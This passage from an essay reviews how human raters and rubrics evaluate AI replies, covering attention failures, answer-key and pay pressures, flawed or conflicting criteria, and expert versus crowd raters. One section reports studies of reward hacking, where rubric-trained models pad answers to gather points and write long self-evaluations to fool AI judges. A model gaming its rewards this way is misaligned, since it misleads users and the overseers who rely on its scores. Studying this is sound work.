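The percentages from radiology don't carry over to raters of text. A radiologist can scroll past a whole region of the body, but a rater who reads a reply will usually see most of its sentences. She is more likely to leave something unexamined by skimming or by not opening an attached file. Almost anyone can see the gorilla once somebody points to it, but a wrong drug dose looks just like a right one to a reader without medical training, so missing that error is more a matter of knowledge than attention.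 Looking harder at the reply also won't help her notice advice that the model left out.

The experiments also depend on surprising each participant only once. Hults and colleagues explain that people who know something odd may appear will devote some attention to it, so the task no longer strictly measures inattentional blindness. Someone who has rated chatbots for months has seen many odd replies and may be more alert than a radiologist taking the gorilla test for the first time, but she may also have stopped caring. It still seems likely that competent raters can miss a large and serious fault when their task directs their attention elsewhere.

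### Stopping after the first fault

Radiologists have long known that finding one abnormality makes them more likely to miss another in the same image. They call this satisfaction of search, after an early theory that the reader feels satisfied and stops looking. *Satisfaction of search* (Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues, August 2026) tested that theory with a game in which sixty online participants looked for faint faces in pictures of forests. Each picture contained an obvious face, a well-camouflaged one, both or neither, and participants clicked an X when they thought they had found everything.

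Participants found 58% of the camouflaged faces that appeared alone, but only 48% of the same faces when the picture also contained an obvious one. They also gave up sooner, searching for an average of 12.8 seconds in total when they found the obvious face but missed the camouflaged one, compared with 16.5 seconds when they missed a lone camouflaged face. Those who searched longer after finding the first face tended to find more of the camouflaged ones. Participants had 30 minutes for 60 pictures, or 30 seconds each, and used less than 19 seconds on average, so the time limit did not force them to stop.

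A comparison of this kind can exaggerate the effect. If researchers count only the pictures in which people found the obvious face first, they throw out those in which the camouflaged face was easy enough to be the first find. Even if one find had no influence on the next, the remaining pictures would be harder than average. Hollingworth and colleagues correct for this with a formula from earlier work:

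expected rate = a × q / (a × q + 1 − a)

Here *a* is the detection rate for camouflaged faces that appear alone (0.583), and *q* is the share of double finds in which the obvious face was found first (about 0.88). The expected rate is about 55%, but the observed rate in those pictures was 46%, so a real effect remains. Eighteen radiologists who played a shorter version showed a larger drop, from 69% to 50%, but the group was too small for a precise estimate.

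Early stopping only partly explains why people miss a second abnormality after finding the first. *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”* (Adamo, Gereke and colleagues, 2021) reviews experiments in which readers spent as long on images with two abnormalities as on images with one, and still missed more. In one study of chest X-rays, radiologists had looked at about 90% of the abnormalities they missed. Two other theories fit these cases better. The first find may use up attention and memory, or it may lead the reader to look for more of the same. In a simulated baggage-screening task, people missed the second target more often when it differed from the first.

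None of these people were rating text, but a rater often has a better reason to stop looking than they did. If one violation fails a reply, finding more can't change the verdict. The violation she records will then usually be the easiest one to see, and raters who work from a checklist will probably see a listed one first.

### Examples that workers copy

Instructions also direct attention through their examples. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) studied 14 datasets for testing language models, in which crowd workers wrote questions after reading instructions and sample questions. On average, 72.7% of a dataset's sample questions shared one dominant pattern of wording, and the same pattern appeared in about 60% of the workers' questions. In one dataset meant to test numerical reasoning in general, seven of the ten sample questions asked how many field goals,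 yards, points or touchdowns there were, and 62.5% of the workers' questions followed that pattern.

To check whether people would have written such questions anyway, Parmar and colleagues collected questions about the duration of events from ten participants, with and without examples in the instructions. The pattern "how long" accounted for 68% of the questions with examples and 38% without. The number of distinct patterns rose from 4 to 10 when the examples were removed.

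This work is now mainly of historical interest, and its crowd workers wrote data rather than judging it. They could finish the task easily by copying the form of a sample question, and raters have no equivalent shortcut. Still, a rater who has studied 20 examples of harmful replies may well look for replies that resemble them, as the baggage screeners did better with a second target like the first. Parmar and colleagues suggest showing each worker a different random selection from a large pool of examples, which would be easy to try with raters.

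### Nowhere to put it

A rater who recognizes an unlisted fault still needs a way to report it. The physicians who noticed the odd sentence in Kates and colleagues' experiment were working on paper, and most of them underlined it, circled it or copied it into the response area. One wrote "ha, ha, ha" in the margin. An online form with only four yes-or-no buttons leaves no room for such notes. The rater can answer the four questions correctly and leave the fault unreported, or misuse an item, for instance by marking the comforting reply as unclear. That at least lowers the reply's score, but anyone who reads the results will look for a problem with the writing.

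A comment field gives her somewhere to write, but somebody has to read it. Only one of the physicians said they would contact the radiology department about the strange sentence. A developer who looks only at scores will also miss whatever raters put in a notes field, such as the factual errors in Ariel and Laban's scheme. (A later section takes up open comments as a remedy.)

### When a correct report counts as an error

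Companies that buy ratings need some protection against people who click at random. They often mix in test questions whose answers the project leaders have fixed in advance, and remove raters who get too many wrong. This works well for faults listed in the instructions, but it can penalize raters who correctly notice a fault that isn't listed.

Suppose a project requires 90% accuracy on 50 test questions. Two raters each make four ordinary mistakes, which would give them both 92%. One of them also marks down three other replies for an unlisted fault, but the answer key treats those replies as acceptable. Her score drops to 86% and she loses the work, while the rater who didn't notice the fault keeps it.

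Project leaders tend to choose clear cases as test questions, so such conflicts may be rare. But test questions only work if raters can't tell them apart from ordinary ones. A rater who wants to keep her job therefore has to treat every reply as a possible test, and the safe answer is whatever she thinks is in the answer key.

Other projects have no answer key and score each rater by agreement with colleagues. Suppose three people rate each reply, the majority decides, and each rater independently notices a particular fault with probability *p*. A rater who reports the fault is outvoted if both others miss it, which happens with probability (1 − *p*)².

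| Chance that any one rater notices the fault | Chance that a rater who reports it is outvoted |
|---|---|
| 80% | 4% |
| 50% | 25% |
| 20% | 64% |
| 10% | 81% |

The penalty is therefore heaviest for reporting faults that few people notice. Raters can safely report a listed fault that most others catch, but a rater who reports a subtle, unlisted one will usually look careless. This scoring gives raters another reason to guess what the client wants, as some workers do in Munir and colleagues' review.

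The checks are defensible, since random clicking is a real problem and a rater who disagrees with all the others is often wrong. They do harm when every answer that differs from the key or the majority is counted as an error without review. A project could send these answers to a reviewer before they affect anyone's score, and correct the key when the rater turns out to be right. This costs money, and it only works if raters trust the process enough to disagree.

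### Pace, pay and job security

Time limits and piece rates discourage raters from reporting faults, even when nobody marks the reports wrong. In Ruggeri and colleagues' study, annotators who had to give reasons took two and a half times as long as those who gave only labels, so at a flat rate per sentence they would earn 40% as much an hour. An unlisted fault takes more explanation than a listed one, which the rater can report by ticking a box, and under a piece rate she isn't paid for the extra time.

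Complaints about pace date back to at least 2023. That year, Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* relayed a Bloomberg report about contractors who reviewed answers from Google's Bard chatbot at high speed, some for as little as $14 an hour. According to Slashdot, one contract worker warned the US Congress the same year that the pace would make Bard "faulty" and "dangerous".

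More recent accounts suggest that many raters are in a weak position to dispute a guideline or a score. The Communications Workers of America (CWA), a union, quotes an evaluator at GlobalLogic, a Google contractor, as saying "I am treated like a robot". Casilli's *New Report by AFP* reproduces a news agency story about GlobalLogic's dismissal of almost 250 people in September 2025, after several had complained about pay. The timing doesn't prove that the complaints led to the dismissals, but the remaining raters could easily have concluded that they did. These accounts document insecure, fast-paced work. It is reasonable to infer that these conditions also keep raters quiet about unlisted faults, and a study could test this by planting such faults and varying the pay and scoring rules.

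According to Slashdot's summary of a WIRED article on what appear to be the same layoffs, these raters often had specialist knowledge and needed a master's degree or a doctorate. They should be among the people most likely to notice a fault that the guideline's writers had missed. According to internal documents that WIRED saw, GlobalLogic seemed to be using raters' work to train a system to score replies automatically, so that system could also miss faults that raters don't report.

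## Missing, wrong and undecided criteria

Even a rater who notices everything and has room to report it can reach a bad verdict if the criteria are faulty. Suppose a developer writes a new rubric for replies to the user who has lost a job. It could be defective in three ways:

- A criterion is missing. No item covers unemployment benefits, so a reply that leaves them out loses nothing.
- A criterion points at the wrong thing. One item requires at least three sentences of sympathy, so a reply with one kind sentence and excellent advice fails it.
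- Two criteria conflict. One item requires a full plan, and another requires a reply short enough for a frightened person to take in. Each of two replies meets one of these items, and nothing in the rubric settles which item matters more.

If a criterion is missing, raters don't penalize the fault it would have covered. If a criterion is wrong, raters mark down the better reply, and they may agree perfectly. If criteria conflict, raters fall back on their own preferences, and a developer who sees them disagree may conclude that they were careless.

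### Right and wrong criteria

In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of criteria matters. They collected 1,147 pairs of AI responses that people had already ranked, favoring difficult pairs, such as those in which the worse response was longer or looked more polished. For each prompt, two expert annotators independently drafted yes-or-no criteria without seeing the responses, and a senior reviewer merged the drafts. Most of the finished rubrics have four to six items.

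Two people with experience in evaluating language models then judged 100 of the pairs. They chose the better response 92% of the time with the human-written rubrics and 61% of the time with rubrics written by Google's Gemini, where guessing would give 50%. When Gemini was the judge, its accuracy fell from 83% with the human-written rubrics to 54% with its own.

The two annotators judged no pairs without a rubric, so their result shows that a good rubric works better than a bad one, but not that either works better than the annotators' own judgment. Gemini's rubrics lowered their accuracy if they would have scored 80% unaided, but raised it slightly if they would have scored 55%. The annotators were also supposed to follow the rubric, so they may have had to choose a response they could see was worse.

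In one of the study's examples, the model-written rubric omits one criterion and gets another wrong. A user asks for Java code that converts SQL queries into MongoDB queries and wants it "to handle all the cases". No realistic program can do that. The human-written rubric requires the response to admit this, define which queries it supports and supply code for those. The model-written rubric instead requires particular tools the user never requested, such as the JSqlParser library. It has no item on feasibility and treats "all the cases" as a requirement to meet.

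One response claims to handle every case but converts only some of them. The other explains that the request is infeasible and offers a solution for a limited set of queries. The second wins under the human-written rubric but loses under the model-written one because it is incomplete. A rater who faithfully applies the model-written rubric will therefore penalize a response for being honest about its limits.

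The same reversal happens when a user asks how much 120,000 in savings will grow to over 30 years but gives no interest rate. The model-written rubric checks the arithmetic, so a response that invents a rate of 3% scores higher than one that asks for the rate.

Zhang and colleagues also compared rubrics from five automatic methods with the human ones, item by item. The best method recovered 54% of the human criteria and the worst 26%. Between 54% and 76% of the model-written items matched nothing in the human rubrics. Many of these extra items may be harmless, since the human writers deliberately kept their lists short, but they did not make up for the missing criteria. As a judge, Gemini 3 Flash reached 75% accuracy with two human criteria per prompt, but stayed at about 57% with its own rubrics, however many criteria it wrote.

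### Criteria that people discover while grading

RubricBench's human writers drafted their criteria from the prompt alone, although the team later checked some of the rubrics against real responses. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar and colleagues doubt that people can write a complete list before seeing any outputs. They describe "criteria drift", in which people need criteria to grade outputs but discover some of those criteria only by grading.

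Nine people who build products with language models used a tool called EvalGen to write checks for an AI system that picks out well-known names from tweets. EvalGen suggests criteria, collects thumbs-up and thumbs-down grades on sample outputs, and looks for automatic checks that match the grades. The participants had up to 40 minutes and thought aloud as they worked.

Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they met a new type of bad output. Five also changed what an existing criterion meant. Another participant had to rethink a rule against hashtags after seeing that some outputs turned "#Nike" into "Nike", and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." One participant twice marked an output as bad only to be consistent with earlier grades, which would raise a project's agreement score but not its accuracy.

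Two participants began by failing any output that contained something other than a proper noun, but later wanted to pass outputs in which most of the entries were proper nouns. They may have discovered a more sensible standard, or they may have just got used to the fault. The study can't show which, because nobody had an independent list of the faults.

The study makes it likely that a list fixed beforehand will be incomplete, but with nine volunteers and no comparison group it can't show by how much. Its participants were also writing criteria for their own use, whereas a paid rater who discovers halfway through a batch that the list is incomplete usually can't change the form. Shankar and colleagues suspect that more time would not settle the criteria, because people adapt them to the outputs they see, and a new model will produce different outputs.

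Later studies test this idea only indirectly. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, had 63 researchers rate the same research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart. Individual scores changed considerably, with a test-retest reliability of only 0.59, where 1 would mean identical scores. But the average rose by a statistically insignificant 0.44 points out of 10, and the researchers gave originality, clarity and the other criteria about the same importance both times. That looks more like noise than a change of standards. However, the form had eight fixed dimensions, so the researchers could not add new criteria.

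*Feedback-to-Rubrics* (2026) comes closer to a test. It revised rubrics using experts' comments on particular texts. According to an AI judge, the revisions covered more of a reference rubric in five of six domains and no less in the sixth, though they also added a few inappropriate criteria. Some toolmakers now assume criteria drift will occur. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) describes a scoring tool that derives its criteria from scored examples because users can't be expected to state them at the start.

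### When the rubric supports either answer

A rubric can contain all the right criteria and still not determine which response is better. In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who asks how to get to campus. Response A suggests walking or taking the bus and mentions that walking is free. Response B briefly recommends one option.

| Criterion | A | B | First weighting | Second weighting |
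|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names two travel options | yes | no | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Mentions travel cost | yes | no | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Selects one option | no | yes | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Uses at most 12 words | no | yes | 0.15 | 0.35 |

A wins by 0.70 to 0.30 under the first weighting, and B wins by the same margin under the second. The rubric allows both weightings, so anyone who names a winner has added a value judgment, for instance that a thorough answer is better than a decisive one. Pan and colleagues, who mainly study AI judges, use the term "silent value completion" for a verdict that depends on such an unstated judgment.

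To find out how often this happens, they built a test called TradeoffBench. In its strictest version, six open-weight models received only the criterion scores for each pair of answers, so they had no text to misread. The instructions allowed them to name a winner only if it was better on at least one criterion and worse on none, and explicitly ruled out a majority vote. The models got every clear case right but named a winner in 9% to 81% of the 1,345 conflicts. Whenever a model kept its choice after the two answers swapped places, it had chosen the answer that met more criteria, as the forbidden majority vote would.

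Models that reasoned before answering broke the rule in only 2 of 9,720 judgments. But reasoning can't make up for a priority missing from the rubric. When OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol judged actual answers under a rubric with no rule for trade-offs, it picked a winner in 176 of 400 conflicts, and in 119 of those it did not state the trade-off it had assumed. With an explicit rule and a simpler answer format, it picked no winners in the same conflicts.

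TradeoffBench doesn't test people, but Pan and colleagues also analyzed existing human ratings from a collection called HUMAINE, in which people compared chatbots on four criteria and chose an overall winner. When one chatbot won on three criteria and the other won on the fourth, raters chose the first as the overall winner about 96% of the time, leaving ties aside. These raters evidently share a rule of following the majority of criteria. A developer may not want that rule, because in 238 of the 756 conflicts of this type, the criterion they overrode was trust, ethics and safety.

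Stating the priorities would fix that problem, but it would not make raters agree on whether a response meets each criterion. In MultiPref, another collection, four people compared each pair of answers on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. When Pan and colleagues applied the strict rule to each rater's own criterion scores, the result contradicted that rater's overall choice in only 0.6% of 2,707 comparisons, but this rose to 28.8% when they used the other three raters' average scores instead. A project could reasonably ask raters for their criterion scores as well as a winner, and let them answer "undecided".

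### When the rubric becomes a training reward

An omission from the rubric matters more once a developer trains a model to score well on it. Suppose 100 of the model's replies contain 20 faults, ten that the rubric lists and ten that it doesn't, and training cuts the listed faults to two. Even if the unlisted faults stay at ten, they now make up 83% of the remaining faults. Raters who keep using the same rubric will report that the model is almost faultless.

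Training can also make unlisted faults more common. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small open model on medical questions, with an AI judge scoring its answers against rubrics. Three stronger AI judges then compared the trained model with the original. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they judged without them. On seven-point scales, completeness had risen by 1.07 points, but factual correctness had fallen by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

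Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the cause is what the rubrics rewarded. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only about 9% was for being correct or leaving something out. A rubric writer can list the facts an answer should contain but not every way it could mislead. The trained model wrote longer answers with more claims, including more false ones. This evidence is correlational, and the researchers did not repeat the training to see how much the results vary.

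A rubric that only requires things to be present is easy to exploit. *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (2026) includes a task in which a model assigns diagnosis codes to a medical case. One answer gave the code for an injury's external cause, such as a fall, as the main diagnosis. Coding rules forbid this, but the answer met all four criteria because the rubric required only that the code appear. Negative criteria did not solve the problem because they covered only the errors their writer had anticipated. The paper recommends a separate check of whether the whole answer is correct.

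Mahmoud and colleagues cite a 2025 project in which models wrote long evaluations of their own answers to fool the judge. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) added criteria during training as new weaknesses appeared, including a rule against overlong lists of details. This is an automated form of criteria drift, and it depends on something outside the rubric to detect each new weakness.

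*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) disputes that missing criteria are the main cause. In its experiments, from September 2026, training a small model on medical rubrics raised the model's score on that type of rubric from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score on separate criteria, written by physicians and not used in training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When told "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both physician criteria. One of these required that the advice to see a doctor not be buried in text.

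The paper attributes the problem to adding up points. If correct advice about urgent care and a reminder to drink water earn the same number of points, the model will learn to collect the easy points. The researchers showed this by editing answers from the untrained model. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless rewording could change it. They then awarded points only when a whole group of criteria was met, without rewording the criteria, and this recovered about a third of the lost score. Asking the judge for one score on the whole list recovered nearly 40%.

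Those are large effects for a change in scoring alone, but they leave more than half of the loss unexplained. The paper also acknowledges that no criterion forbade burying the key advice or recommending a needless high-risk test, so the list was missing criteria. Adding clauses that named failures of this sort gained only another 2.3 points, so filling gaps in the list is not a complete remedy either. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) allow for both causes in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*. They find that models favor the qualities that many criteria cover, and that the score diverges from true quality when some quality has no criterion.

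The damage also depends on the task. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the same training made answers less appropriate in medicine, science and dialogue but more appropriate in writing. AI judges that saw no rubric also preferred the trained model's writing. The researchers don't know why writing differed. Other teams try to make rubrics harder to exploit, for example by hiding a random part of the rubric at each training step. *RubricArmor* (2026) mentions this method and proposes repairing the rubric before training begins.

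### What good rubrics add

Defenders of rubrics can reply that these are arguments against bad rubrics, and that a good one written for the specific task beats both a generic rubric and none at all. For AI judges, there is strong evidence that they are right. Unlike the small study with people, RubricBench's main experiment did include judging without a rubric:

| AI judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human-written rubric |
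|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Even the judges' own flawed rubrics helped somewhat, and the human-written ones helped far more. The gain would probably be smaller on ordinary material, because the benchmark over-represents pairs in which a superficial judge picks the wrong response. This is also why two of the judges scored below 50% without a rubric.

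*RubricRAG* (Dhole and Agichtein, 2026) compared rubrics with different levels of detail on health questions. AI judges told good answers from bad ones most accurately with criteria written for the particular question. They did worse with criteria shared by many questions, partly because good and bad answers often both met them, but the 37 shared criteria sorted by type of situation still worked better than no rubric. The test was easy, though, because the good answers came from physicians and a model had written the bad ones to satisfy the rubrics of unrelated questions. A rubric for the right question was almost certain to expose the bad answers.

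Rubrics can also help in training. Chen and colleagues conclude from their survey that checklists of separately checkable items consistently outperform reward models that give a single score. The additive rubrics in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* harmed the small model's medical advice but raised its average over seven benchmarks from 39.2 to 45.6.

Findings about AI judges may not apply to people using a rubric, because a model may hardly respond to what a criterion means. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the meaning of criteria for health conversations and left the responses unchanged. A person would presumably notice the reversal. The verdict should have flipped every time, but it flipped in only 16.8% of pairs with the model Gemma and 32.2% with LLaMA.

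The evidence for people is narrower. RubricBench's two annotators did far better with good criteria than with bad ones. The radiologists' tick list and Ariel and Laban's written rules also seem to have helped people, but those results concern only listed faults. It would be useful to have comparable annotators judge RubricBench's 100 pairs without a rubric, which would take little preparation because the pairs and their rankings already exist.

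## Experts and crowd workers compared

Written criteria can make up for some of what a rater doesn't know, as they did for Ariel and Laban's two lay raters. But a rater can't learn German or pharmacology from a guideline, so a project with a fixed budget has to choose between hiring people who know more and building a better rating scheme. The clearest comparison comes from machine translation, where researchers have tried different raters and different schemes on the same texts.

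### The same translations on the same scale

The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs a yearly contest between translation systems and has people rate the results. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) re-evaluated part of the 2020 contest with new raters. The systems are obsolete, but the study's design partly separates the effect of the raters' knowledge from the effect of the rating scheme.

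The study used ten translations, some written by people, of each of two news collections, one translated from English to German and the other from Chinese to English. Crowd workers and professional translators separately scored each segment, usually about a sentence, from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect). Another group of professionals marked individual errors instead. The table shows where each human translation ranked.

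| Human translation | Original WMT rating | Crowd, 0–6 scale | Professionals, 0–6 scale | Professionals, error marking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German, B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| German, A | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| German, P (paraphrase) | 10 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| English, A | not rated | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| English, B | 9 | 7 | 2 | 2 |

The professionals ranked every human translation above every machine translation, even on the simple scale. The human translations kept the same ranks when the professionals marked errors instead, so the choice of rater affected the ranking more than the choice of scheme.

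English B's rise from 9th to 2nd exaggerates the effect of expertise. In the original evaluation, crowd workers compared each output with another English translation instead of the Chinese source, which can penalize a good translation for being worded differently. On the 0–6 scale, where raters saw the source, crowd workers ranked English B 7th. Even that rank means little, because seven of the ten crowd scores lay within 0.08 points of each other. Crowd workers also hardly told the translations apart for German, where their scores spanned 0.46 points, compared with 1.84 for the professionals.

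The professionals' knowledge made a difference with German P, which linguists had produced by paraphrasing an existing translation as freely as they could. Freitag and colleagues think crowd workers prefer literal translations, which are easier to check against the source, whereas a translator can see that a free translation is correct.

This comparison has limitations. Each segment received three professional ratings but only one from the crowd. The professionals may have been more careful as well as more knowledgeable, and they may share the tastes of the people who wrote the human translations. No crowd workers marked errors, so the experiment can't show how much the detailed scheme would have helped them.

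### What the error scheme added

The error-marking scheme that Freitag and colleagues adapted is called Multidimensional Quality Metrics, or MQM. Raters give each error a category, such as mistranslation or grammar, and a severity. The weights are as follows:

- A major error, which could mislead or confuse the reader, costs 5 points.
- A minor error costs 1 point, or 0.1 if it only concerns punctuation.
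- A segment too garbled to analyze costs 25 points.
- A neutral remark, such as a personal preference, costs nothing.

A segment with one mistranslated word, one awkward phrase and one misplaced quotation mark therefore scores 6.1, and lower scores are better. Freitag and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors and chose 5 because it balanced stable rankings well with the ability to tell systems apart. They did not measure how much each kind of error harms a reader.

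Freitag and colleagues found a larger gap between human and machine translations with error marking than with the simple scale, but the two methods use different units. In Chinese to English, the best machine scored 4.03 on the simple scale and the human translation, English B, scored 4.29. Under error marking, the machine had 39% more error points than English B. The gap was 1.9 times the spread among the machine systems on the simple scale and 1.7 times under error marking, so it did not widen by that measure.

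The stronger argument for the scheme is that it locates faults. Mistranslation accounted for most major errors in both language pairs, and a developer could not have learned that from scores between 0 and 6. The two professional methods also agreed much less about individual segments than about whole systems. Their rank correlation on segments was only about 0.5, so a reliable ranking of systems is not enough for finding particular failures.

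The raters had a long list of categories but short written instructions. Freitag and colleagues "resisted the temptation" to add rules for special cases, such as whether to convert inches to centimeters, and relied on the raters' judgment instead. They added the category for garbled segments only after a pilot run, much as the EvalGen users discovered criteria while grading.

Raters could label errors that fit no category as "Other", but they did so for only 0.5% of the errors in German and 0.1% of those in English. The list may have covered almost every error, or raters may have put unfamiliar errors into the nearest category. The scheme also limited raters to five errors per segment, so a sixth would have gone unrecorded even if a rater noticed it.

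### How translation evaluation works now

WMT has since moved to professional annotators and a simpler error scheme. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that most language pairs in the 2025 contest used Error Span Annotation (ESA). Annotators highlight errors and label them minor or major, without assigning a category, and then score the translation from 0 to 100. Two language pairs kept MQM. According to *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025), ESA's developers say the simpler scheme also allows non-expert raters.

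*Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (Popov, Negodin and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to be careful about who the raters are. In the study, two groups of new annotators reassessed English–Russian translations from WMT's 2024 contest. One group, native Russian speakers with advanced English, used ESA and did not need a degree or any experience in translation. The other group, 13 professional translators who had passed editing tests and interviews, used a new scheme called RATE, which has ten error categories plus "Other", and five levels of severity.

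| Raters | Scheme | Median time per segment | Errors marked per segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMT's annotators | ESA | 34 seconds | 0.65 |
| Advanced English speakers | ESA | 2.5 minutes | 3.34 |
| Professional translators | RATE | 6.3 minutes | 4.66 |

Under nearly the same protocol, the second group marked five times as many errors as the first. Popov and colleagues conclude that choosing annotators may matter even more than choosing the protocol. But the second group also took more than four times as long, and its guidelines contained extra examples of errors in Russian. The number of errors marked rose roughly in proportion to the time spent, so patience may explain as much of the difference as skill. Having the same annotators use more than one of the schemes would have helped separate the two, but no group did.

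Popov and colleagues also found that the translators marked 90% of the errors marked by WMT's annotators, but only 65% of those marked by the advanced English speakers. The remaining 35% may include both false alarms and errors that the translators missed or tolerated, but nobody can tell how many of each without a trusted answer key.

MQM's core list has 36 subcategories, but Popov and colleagues point out that it has no category for tautology, a common fault in Russian. A translator would presumably notice a tautology anyway, but someone who had learned about translation faults from the list might not.

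WMT (2026) planned to collect its 2026 ratings with contrastive ESA, in which annotators see several translations of the same text side by side. *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) tested this method with professional translators. Showing three translations at once instead of one cut the average time per segment from 78 to 54 seconds, and the average difference between two annotators' scores fell from 20 to 17 points out of 100.

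Zouhar and colleagues expected that finding a mistake in one translation would help annotators find it in another, but the number of errors marked per segment fell from 1.9 to 1.5. Annotators may have stopped recording trivial errors or started missing real ones. The better agreement and the saved time don't show which happened, so a team that wants to find as many errors as possible should hesitate before adopting the method.

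A smaller trial by the same team was more encouraging. Annotators saw one translation at a time, with either the usual ESA interface or a version with clearer guidelines, a tutorial and a description of each score range. The clearer version improved agreement, narrowing the gap between annotators from 15.9 to 13.4 points, and raised the number of errors marked per segment from 2.8 to 3.5. Again, there was no answer key to check how many of the extra marks were correct.

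### When knowledge misleads

Another of Aroyo and Welty's seven myths is "Experts Are Better". They asked medical experts and crowd workers to choose the medical relation that each sentence expresses, with 30 crowd workers per sentence. The crowd's answers included 91% of the experts' annotations. The experts agreed with each other on only 30% of the sentences, and the crowd's most popular answer matched 95% of those agreed annotations.

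The 91% is weak evidence of the crowd's skill. The task offered 14 options, counting "none" and "other". If 30 people each picked one at random, the chance that at least one would pick the expert's answer would be 1 − (13/14)³⁰, or about 89%. A large crowd will therefore include the expert's answer almost regardless of skill. The 95% is better evidence, because random choices would rarely make the right answer the most popular one. However, it covers only the sentences on which experts agreed, and these were probably the easiest.

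Aroyo and Welty found that experts were much more likely than lay workers to see a relation they knew to be true in a sentence that did not express it. One sentence said that a physician was the first to identify the relationship between hemophilia and hemophilic arthropathy, a joint disease. The experts marked hemophilia as the cause of the joint disease, which is medically true, but the sentence only says that the two are related. Crowd workers marked no relation.

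| Relation | Crowd accuracy | Expert accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses | 72% | 89% |
| Is a symptom of | 63% | 79% |
| Treats | 81% | 88% |
| Is associated with | 87% | 31% |
| All relations | 81% | 79% |

The two groups' averages are almost equal, but the experts did better on some distinctions that require medical knowledge and far worse on the vague relation "associated with". Someone who compared only the averages would miss these differences and conclude that it didn't matter which group they hired.

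Expert knowledge helps a rater check an output against the facts, for instance to spot a wrong drug dose, but it can mislead a rater who is judging what the output itself tells the reader. Suppose a model tells a user who has lost their job to "file right away". An employment adviser knows that this means filing a claim for unemployment benefits with the state, and may pass the reply as correct. A frightened user may not know what to file or where, and a lay rater would probably notice the omission.

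The same difficulty appears in evaluations of current medical models. *ClinConsensus* (2026) compared two groups of physicians and an AI judge on 82,500 decisions about whether replies met rubric items. The hard cases were often broadly plausible replies that left something implicit, such as when to seek emergency care or which medication limits apply. One physician may give credit for an implied step that another requires the reply to state. The stricter reading is safer for a patient who needs the instruction spelled out.

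Experts and lay people may also care about different things. Aroyo and Welty cite two studies of descriptive tags, one for videos and one for museum objects. In each, only 14% of lay users' tags appeared in the professionals' vocabulary or documentation. Describing an item is different from finding faults in it, but the result suggests that a panel of only specialists could overlook complaints that ordinary users would make immediately.

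### A scheme built from what lay readers notice

Freitag and colleagues did not give the detailed scheme to crowd workers. Dou, Forbes and colleagues (2021) gave crowd workers a similar scheme for ordinary English prose in *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?* Other researchers had just reported that untrained readers could no longer reliably tell GPT-3's writing from a person's. Dou and colleagues thought such readers might still find its faults if they had a good vocabulary for describing them. The models they tested are now only of historical interest.

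Scarecrow is a list of ten labels for problems in generated text, including redundancy, self-contradiction, bad math and drifting away from the prompt. It started from linguistic analysis and errors already seen in generated text, and was then refined through several pilot rounds in which 30 crowd workers made 750 annotations of 60 paragraphs without a fixed set of labels. "Incoherent" covers text that is confusing but fits none of the other language errors. "Needs Google" lets workers mark a claim they can't verify without guessing whether it is false.

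Workers earned $40 for a training task with a test, and only those who scored at least 90 out of 100 could continue. They then highlighted problems in news paragraphs written by models and by people, and gave each problem a type, a severity and a written explanation. They marked more than 41,000 passages. The results distinguished several models from one another and from human writers, and showed, for example, that larger models made fewer factual errors but were no better at math.

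In the pilots, most of the problems that workers marked were real, but each worker missed many. Dou and colleagues therefore assigned ten workers to every paragraph. When they compared one worker with the other nine, the results varied greatly by type:

| Error type | Share of one worker's marks that others also made | Share of others' marks that one worker found |
|---|---|---|
| Redundant | 88% | 35% |
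| Drifts from the prompt | 88% | 31% |
| Bad math | 72% | 14% |
| Factually wrong | 22% | 3% |

If a worker has a 20% chance of noticing a fault, ten workers who notice independently have an 89% chance that at least one will find it. If each worker's chance is 3%, the combined chance is 26%. Adding lay raters therefore works much better for faults that anyone might notice than for faults that few of them could recognize. The low first figure for factual errors is also ambiguous, because a worker who is alone in marking a statement may be the only one who knows it is false.

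Scarecrow shows that lay people can describe many faults in fluent text after an hour or two of training. Dou and colleagues did not test a group without the list of error types, so we don't know how much the list improved detection. They recognized that a list could narrow attention. They encourage later users to revise the types and do not want the definitions to "get in the way of humans describing problems with text".

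### Who counts as an expert

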